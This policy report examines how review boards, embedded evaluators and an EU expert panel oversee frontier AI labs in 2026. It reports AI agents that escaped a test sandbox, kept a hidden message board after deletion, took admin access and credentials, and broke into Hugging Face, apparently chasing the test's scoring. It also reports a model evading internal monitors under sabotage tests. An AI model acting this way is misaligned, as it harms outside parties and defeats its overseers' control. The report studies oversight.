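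The Safety and Security Committee therefore sees a proposal late, after the staff have tested the model and the chief executive has probably made up his mind. It can ask for more information, but it has to know what to ask for. The California agreement helps a little by letting the committee's chair attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, but the framework has no provision for sending these reports to the committee.

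The committee can probably halt a release on its own, though the sources differ. In 2024 OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release "along with the full board", and in the 2025 framework only the board can reverse a decision. The attorney general's later statement gives the power to the committee itself, but OpenAI hasn't made its own rules consistent. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). For details of how OpenAI decides on releases, that policy refers readers back to the 2025 appendix.

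According to the attorney general's statement, the committee can stop releases. It would apparently have to persuade the rest of the board to halt a training run.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first serious public test of these arrangements. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then made several decisions about Astra and its planned successors.

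| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run |
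| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Said Astra had reached the Critical level and its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 28 September | Said it was delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after agents had acted in unexpected ways |

These pauses were expensive, which suggests the company was not just trying to look careful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

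It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule. Under the 2025 framework, it must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards "that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new security rules and paused the rest. That may be enough if the new rules were the Critical standard, but the framework gives example safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still planning an update in mid-August, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. On 1 September, it applied the 2025 version's two tests for Critical capability to Astra. OpenAI seems to have worked out the standard as it went along and then judged for itself that Astra had met it.

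An independent board would have been the obvious body to make that judgement, but OpenAI has not said whether its committee did. Three OpenAI documents attribute the decisions to "we" and name neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the Safety Advisory Group. They are *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 7 August; *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the Critical finding and the restart of training; and *Safety overview* (2026), the summary for release day.

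Under the framework, the group should have assessed Astra, the chief executive should have decided, and the committee could have reviewed the result. In practice, the committee might have ordered the August pause, approved a pause that managers proposed, or only heard about it afterwards. OpenAI has a working review board if the committee ordered the pause. If managers stopped the training by themselves and the committee heard later, their decision is welcome, but it gives no reason to expect them to stop when they would rather continue.

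The committee's part in the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't public either. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, treated the delay as the company's own change of mind and thought it a good decision. She added that all the leading companies are in a race, and questioned whether the public can trust a company with a competitor close behind to weigh the risks as the public would.

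OpenAI could disclose who approved a release while still letting directors speak freely in private and keeping the details of a cyber weapon secret, which are reasons it could give for its silence. On release day it disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task, which is far more sensitive than the result of a committee vote.

Some activities have to be paused faster than any committee can act. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Four part-time directors could instead check every few weeks how often staff actually paused and who overruled them.

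### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small outside group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees could therefore change who runs the company, but they have no vote on whether to release a particular model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the May 2025 version, under which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions. Before a release, the trustees received the decision, the report on safeguards and any comments from inside and outside the company. The directors also received reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic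 needed the directors' approval to change the policy, but only had to consult the trustees.

OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but its members are directors of the organisation they oversee. Anthropic's trustees are further from the company's finances, but if they disagreed with a release, they could only argue against it and perhaps choose different directors later, probably after the model had been in use for months.

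Anthropic also promised a review by an outside party about once a year. The reviewer was to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. The reviewer could therefore report full compliance in a year when Anthropic followed every step and still released something dangerous. The company has since promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would see much more.

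Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3, which relies on published risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

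The worry about races is a fair argument for this change, since a careful company that stops may only leave the lead to careless ones. But when the race is close, a company is least likely to have a significant lead and most tempted to cut corners, so the new condition removes the promise when outsiders most need it. OpenAI has a similar but milder exception. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

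### How the companies' written promises compare

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three areas and another did it for governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

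The overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The gap between what companies promise and what they could promise was widest in governance, where the median was 20% but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 75%.

The governance scores that bear most directly on review boards are these:

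| What the company has in writing | OpenAI | Anthropic | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk committee of senior managers | 0% | 0% | 90% (G42) |
| An executive in charge of risk | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| A committee that advises the decision-makers | 90% | 10% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| People whose job includes challenging management | 50% | 25% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
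| External audit | 50% | 75% | 90% (G42) |
| A risk committee of the board of directors | 90% | 25% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| An oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |

OpenAI and Anthropic are strong in almost opposite areas, so each could improve a lot by copying the other. All twelve companies scored zero on another criterion that matters for outside reviewers, which is whether a company promises not to interfere with what third parties report.

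There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that has two of the highest scores in the table. They also scored Anthropic's 2025 policy, so version 3 might score higher or lower. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but another project, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

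More importantly, the scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. Their example is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation although it had committed to sharing its test results. OpenAI's 90% for a board committee is likewise based on a passage that lets the committee see, review and ask, and OpenAI would have received the same score if the committee had never met to discuss Astra.

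### Can a company undo its own board?

Whoever creates a board can also rewrite its rules or close it. Google closed its board after nine days, and Axon replaced its board with one that had a narrower role. Anthropic removed a central promise from its policy. When it announced its trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the chief executive, who appoints the group, makes the final decision on them.

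Even directors with full legal authority can lose to the company they oversee. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, including Toner, lost their seats. The fourth, D'Angelo, later joined the Safety and Security Committee. Anyone on that committee who considers blocking an important product will remember the episode, although it isn't a direct precedent because the dispute wasn't about whether to release a model. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

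Some of these boards now have legal duties attached, so a company can't drop them as easily as Google dropped its council. For example, in December 2024 OpenAI planned to separate its nonprofit from the business and leave the nonprofit to do philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California finished their review, the nonprofit kept control and the committee stayed in place. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, advance notice of significant changes in governance. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and California's, Rob Bonta, as promising to keep a close eye on OpenAI.

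Advance notice of a change is weaker than a right to refuse it, but it prevents the change from being made quietly and gives an official time to sue. But the attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were never charities, so this solution can't simply be copied to the rest of the industry.

California's law on frontier models covers more companies. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $40 billion in August 2026, according to NDTV Profit, so the maximum fine per violation equals about 13 minutes of its revenue. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because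 a company can lawfully weaken its framework and then comply with the new version.

Publicity makes it harder for a company to change its governance unnoticed. OpenAI has committed to presenting material changes in its governance framework to the Safety and Security Committee and publishing them, with reasons, within 30 days. But publicity did not stop Anthropic from giving up its pledge, and bad publicity ended Google's council. Publicity gives a company a reason not to make a change, but a company in a close race may decide to make it anyway.

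Both parts of the reply also protect a board better from being closed than from being ignored. Axon's board still existed on the day the company announced its drones. OpenAI could also keep every promise about the committee's membership and formal powers but tell it about decisions too late for it to influence them, and there would be no rule change to alert the attorneys general or the press. To notice the problem, they would have to know what the committee saw before each release, when it saw it and what it decided. OpenAI has published none of this information for Astra.

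## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies in 2026

An outsider who works inside an AI company can learn things the company leaves out of its public reports, such as who approved a release and what they knew at the time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a company's systems and staff. The promises followed a series of security incidents. The best known began at OpenAI during internal training and testing.

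### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

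The trouble had started two months earlier with the message board, which *Not For Private Gain* (2026) dates to 12 May. OpenAI erased it in early July, and three days later the agents found another way to communicate. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and called in law enforcement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

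Two METR staff investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three people could not read that much material, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they admitted the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators still established far more than the public had known, but they had six days to reconstruct two months of events.

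Apollo Research, a firm that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, used the incident to argue for access during development. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier. Such a test also reveals little about the company's own monitoring, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This is a good argument for letting evaluators in early, but OpenAI's engineers had full access in May and still missed the significance of what they saw. Evaluators therefore also need enough time and people to follow up odd findings.

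On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and giving them the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access".

Outsiders had looked at unreleased models before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. Amodei and Altman added the promise of a place inside the company.

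### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture had bought, leads the work. Its staff will test safeguards, try to make models misbehave (red-teaming), and assess how far models do what their developers intend (alignment).

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents and inform the public about risks. But Anthropic said that many details were still being worked out, and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The promise is broader than anything OpenAI later agreed to, but vaguer, and it could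 narrow when lawyers write the contract.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, though this is not the evaluators' budget. Anthropic says the investment is meant to build capacity in this area, while Accenture speaks more generally of "building AI safely".

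Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive. Anthropic said in September that it would announce other evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. It was also discussing a pilot with METR, which would use its own money. METR had already assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary of that assessment, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR disclosed this arrangement.

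### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

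Each organisation has its own task and sees the material OpenAI considers relevant to it.

| Organisation | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix faults | The internal workings of models, which it analyses on its own software |
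| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing tests missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's training and test attempts, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases |

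Apollo has the largest embedded team whose size is public. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's task is more useful than a general search for problems because the claims are specific enough for evidence to contradict them. However, Apollo can investigate only the agreed claims, models and periods.

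OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from them, and Apollo may then explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

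Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the clearest account of its terms. Its staff were due to start a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December. OpenAI does not pay them, but it provides computing power, equipment and desks. It must approve each person and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse casually.

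Transluce controls the content of its report, apart from confidential material that OpenAI asks it to remove. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the Hugging Face attack came from internal testing, and a model may do damage inside a company months before the public can use it. Transluce could find such a problem in December and be unable to tell anyone outside OpenAI until the company released the model.

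Transluce will give its complete findings, including everything OpenAI removes from the public version, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. It can also bring the committee disputes about access, directly if necessary. None of the four evaluators has an announced power to halt anything, and reporting to this committee is the closest any of them comes to it. These reports could also make the committee more effective, because its members would no longer have to rely entirely on managers for information.

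OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR ideally wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. It can still set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed training run. The two organizations had reached only a preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

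Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve models. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is poorly placed to judge models it helps build.

These pilots are too short to count as standing review. In September, the research organisation GovAI recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, but had not settled the details when they announced the pilot.

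### Approved employees and no Slack

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme concerned whom the evaluators could talk to. Apollo can speak only to employees on a list that OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management would probably hesitate to approach one.

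Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports her complaints and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

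OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep outsiders out of Slack. Staff discuss trade secrets and private matters there, and they might write less candidly if evaluators were reading. But they also raise doubts there that nobody has yet put into a formal report. Engineers noticed strange traffic in May, and an evaluator who read a conversation about it might have asked questions weeks before the attack. OpenAI could let evaluators search messages about a particular incident without giving them access to everyone's messages.

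Under a related rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee said in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent evidence for it. This stops an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging remark out of the report if there is no independent evidence for it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited the report's conclusions.

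OpenAI also dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack. Dismissed staff have linked the firings to their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. After the dismissals, the three said they worried that the company was backing away from its promise. When OpenAI announced the November programme, Korbak called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued on behalf of people who help AI whistleblowers that the dismissals showed the danger of self-policing.

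The timing doesn't prove why OpenAI dismissed them. But its remaining employees may be cautious anyway, and an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if they are afraid to speak. A written ban on punishing anyone for talking to an evaluator, with someone outside the company to hear complaints, would help regardless of why these dismissals happened.

Mother Jones concluded that the assessments did not look independent, since OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but Transluce also reports limits on its access, which it describes as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to commission, but has not kept Altman's promise.

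### Other business with the company

On the day Anthropic announced its deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on evaluators' independence. They wanted evaluators to meet at least three conditions:

- no frontier AI company should own or govern them;
- they should not have other significant commercial business with such companies;
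- they should not accept payment or rewards that depend on their findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Since December 2025 it has run a joint business group with Anthropic that promotes Anthropic's products to large companies. Neither company's press release mentioned the group as a possible conflict of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. When NPR asked about it, Accenture referred NPR to the press releases and Anthropic did not reply.

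Accenture can make a reasonable defence. Faculty has tested models for several leading AI companies, and Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, does not need the evaluation fee. Even if Anthropic spent its entire $1 billion on Accenture, the fee would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But Accenture would also risk the joint business if it criticised Anthropic harshly. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and it missed or ignored one of the biggest frauds in American history. Accenture could remove much of the doubt by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the sales business and publishing how it does so.

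Goodfire has a different tie to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value independence, but they also know that OpenAI might make another offer.

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, but critics doubt its independence too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It also uses the companies' models for free, and says that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

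Evaluators' dependence on companies for access to models is harder to fix than their dependence on payment. A company can punish an evaluator that accepts no money by withholding the next model, which leaves the evaluator with little to do. Better funding won't solve this unless the evaluator also has a right to access that the company can't withdraw.

### Few evaluators and little time

Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met the companies' staff during their careers. A rule against every personal connection would therefore exclude many of the best candidates. The Food and Drug Administration gives the same warning about monitoring boards for clinical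 trials, but there are far more doctors and statisticians to choose from than AI evaluators.

Companies often make the shortage worse by giving evaluators very little time. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators work under, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

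Embedding should help with this, because evaluators who already know the company's systems don't have to start over each time. But six people who spend four months at OpenAI can't spend those months at Anthropic or Google. If every leading company honoured its promise at once, they would compete for the same small group of evaluators, whom they would also be trying to hire as employees.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. No such law existed when NPR spoke to him. Such a law would give evaluators a legal right to access, but it would also increase demand for evaluators long before universities and firms could train more of them. It might be wiser to start by requiring a few thorough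 assessments of the most dangerous activities.

### Pooled funding

Pooled funding would stop a company from choosing and paying its own evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. The paper compares this contribution with the average audit fee of a large American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and select and pay the assessors.

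A formula would set the company's contribution, so the company couldn't cut it after a critical report. Koivula and Tlaie would also give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference and penalise companies that retaliate. Their model is the German system of technical inspection, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers before any state required them to.

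The companies could still leave a voluntary fund, or threaten to leave together if its assessors became too strict. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provide the initial funding, so the nonprofit would need firm rules to stop its donors from influencing appointments. They also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. Rotation makes capture less likely, but it loses the detailed knowledge that a standing board is meant to build up, and with so few evaluators there may be no replacements. Staggered terms, with only part of a team leaving at a time, would preserve more of that knowledge.

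### When an evaluator becomes a supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that access alone does not make an evaluator a supervisor. They define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still make a difference. An evaluator working inside a company can detect problems and challenge decisions, but to prevent or interrupt an action, the evaluator would also need independent pay, an escalation path and the power to stop specified actions.

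**Independent pay** means no company pays the people who scrutinise it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the money to come from a pooled fund under an independent body. They judge independence by who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

**An escalation path** sets out in advance who receives a concern and in what order. The concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board of directors, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Without time limits, managers could keep discussing the concern until the training run was over.

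Stop power would cover a short, published list of actions: starting a training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive.

Transluce's pilot meets part of this standard. Transluce takes no fee, though it depends on OpenAI for access and computing power. It can take a dispute to directors who have the authority to stop a release, but the last step is still OpenAI's own committee, not an outside body. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture does not meet the standard on pay, and Anthropic has not said that Accenture's evaluators can stop anything.

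Rosenbacke and colleagues think the companies could grant stop power by contract before any legislature acts. A contract would be an improvement, but a company in a close race might choose to break it and pay the damages. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their scheme would need legislation to last.

An AI company could reasonably object that outsiders might halt expensive work on weak evidence without bearing any of the cost. False alarms are likely in a field with so few agreed tests. The contract could require the supervisor to give written reasons and let each stop lapse after a few days unless the independent body renewed it. A company could also point out that its own staff can react faster than any outsider, but they would still be free to stop work before the supervisor did.

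### Does the comparison with banks hold?

Rosenbacke and colleagues take their model from bank supervision. A bank supervisor can work inside the bank but is paid by the state or from a levy on the industry. The supervisor can ask questions, issue warnings and orders, and, as the most severe measure, withdraw the bank's licence. Supervisors constantly use the milder measures, and banks take these seriously because they know that severe ones could follow, though they rarely do.

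The comparison is right about pay and escalation, but less convincing about how such supervision could begin. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it can start by agreement, as it did in New York when the United States had no central bank. The city's clearing house inspected members that were subject to rumours, and suspended or expelled any that failed. But the clearing house also settled payments between its members, so an expelled bank lost a service it needed every day. An AI company that left a voluntary evaluation scheme would lose some goodwill but could keep training models.

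Bank supervisors also have better measurements. They can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum and order it to raise more if it falls short, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the danger of an AI model.

Credit Suisse is a harder test, because its supervisor, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, had all three things Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. FINMA did not depend on the bank for its pay, had a range of measures it could take and could withdraw the bank's licence. It had expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers. The bank still collapsed over a weekend in March 2023, and its rival UBS took it over. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger tools. The same month, Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

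Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that supervisors must use their powers, not just hold them. The two bank cases also show that independent pay, an escalation path and stop power aren't enough alone. Supervisors may have good reasons to hesitate, though. Withdrawing a large bank's licence could start the panic they are trying to prevent, so their strongest power is almost too destructive to use. An AI supervisor would have less reason to hesitate, because a company can resume a training run after a pause. OpenAI did so in August 2026, at some cost but without lasting damage to its business. In this respect, stop power may suit AI better than banking, provided the supervisor uses it before a model escapes or is stolen.

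Acting early depends on how quickly anyone can understand the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review defined in advance. Companies would also have to state beforehand which checks they must finish before starting the next big step. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that these figures can't show whether a model is safe, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. But if building times kept falling while reviews took as long as before, outsiders would know that unanswered questions about one model were likely to carry over into the next.

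## The European Union's scientific panel on general-purpose AI

The European Union has a panel of 60 experts that helps enforce its rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The panel was created by law, in the AI Act adopted in 2024, whereas the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have access because the companies agreed to it. The panel has only advisory power, but it can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these models. The Commission can then demand information from a company, test its model and restrict its sale.

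### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel. The European Commission picks the members from people who answer a public call and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. It asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for expertise in fields such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or the measurement of computing power. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets one to three seats, provided it has a qualified applicant and the panel as a whole still covers the necessary fields.

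Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, blamed the national quotas on pressure from member states. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. He wanted specialists outside the leading companies who had tested advanced models, because earlier European expert groups had consisted of generalists with little knowledge of the latest technology.

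The panel's membership looks better than Zenner feared. The quotas may have kept out some good candidates, but the European Commission's list includes the kind of people he had in mind, such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world; Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI; and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluation firm Apollo Research. Most members work at universities. Every EU country has at least one member, and 49 of the 60 come from the countries with reserved seats, one more than the minimum.

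During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably look like a conflict, including the interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The ban covers only the term, so people like Brundage face no cooling-off period. It also refers to the expert's own contracts, so it is less clear how it applies to someone like Hobbhahn, since Apollo has agreed to place six people at OpenAI. The panel's secretariat has to manage such conflicts, but the regulation doesn't specify when a member must abstain from a vote. If Hobbhahn stayed out of any alert about OpenAI, the panel would lose the help of someone who knows the company unusually well.

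Another possible conflict involves the Commission. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who sits on the panel, has become Lead Scientific Adviser, whose role is to guide the AI Office. He could therefore vote to send an alert and then advise the people who receive it.

The Commission pays members only when it appoints them to carry out a task that the AI Office has requested. Otherwise they receive travel expenses and sometimes a subsistence allowance. Members may also prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time. This is the panel's most independent work, but the regulation provides no fee for it.

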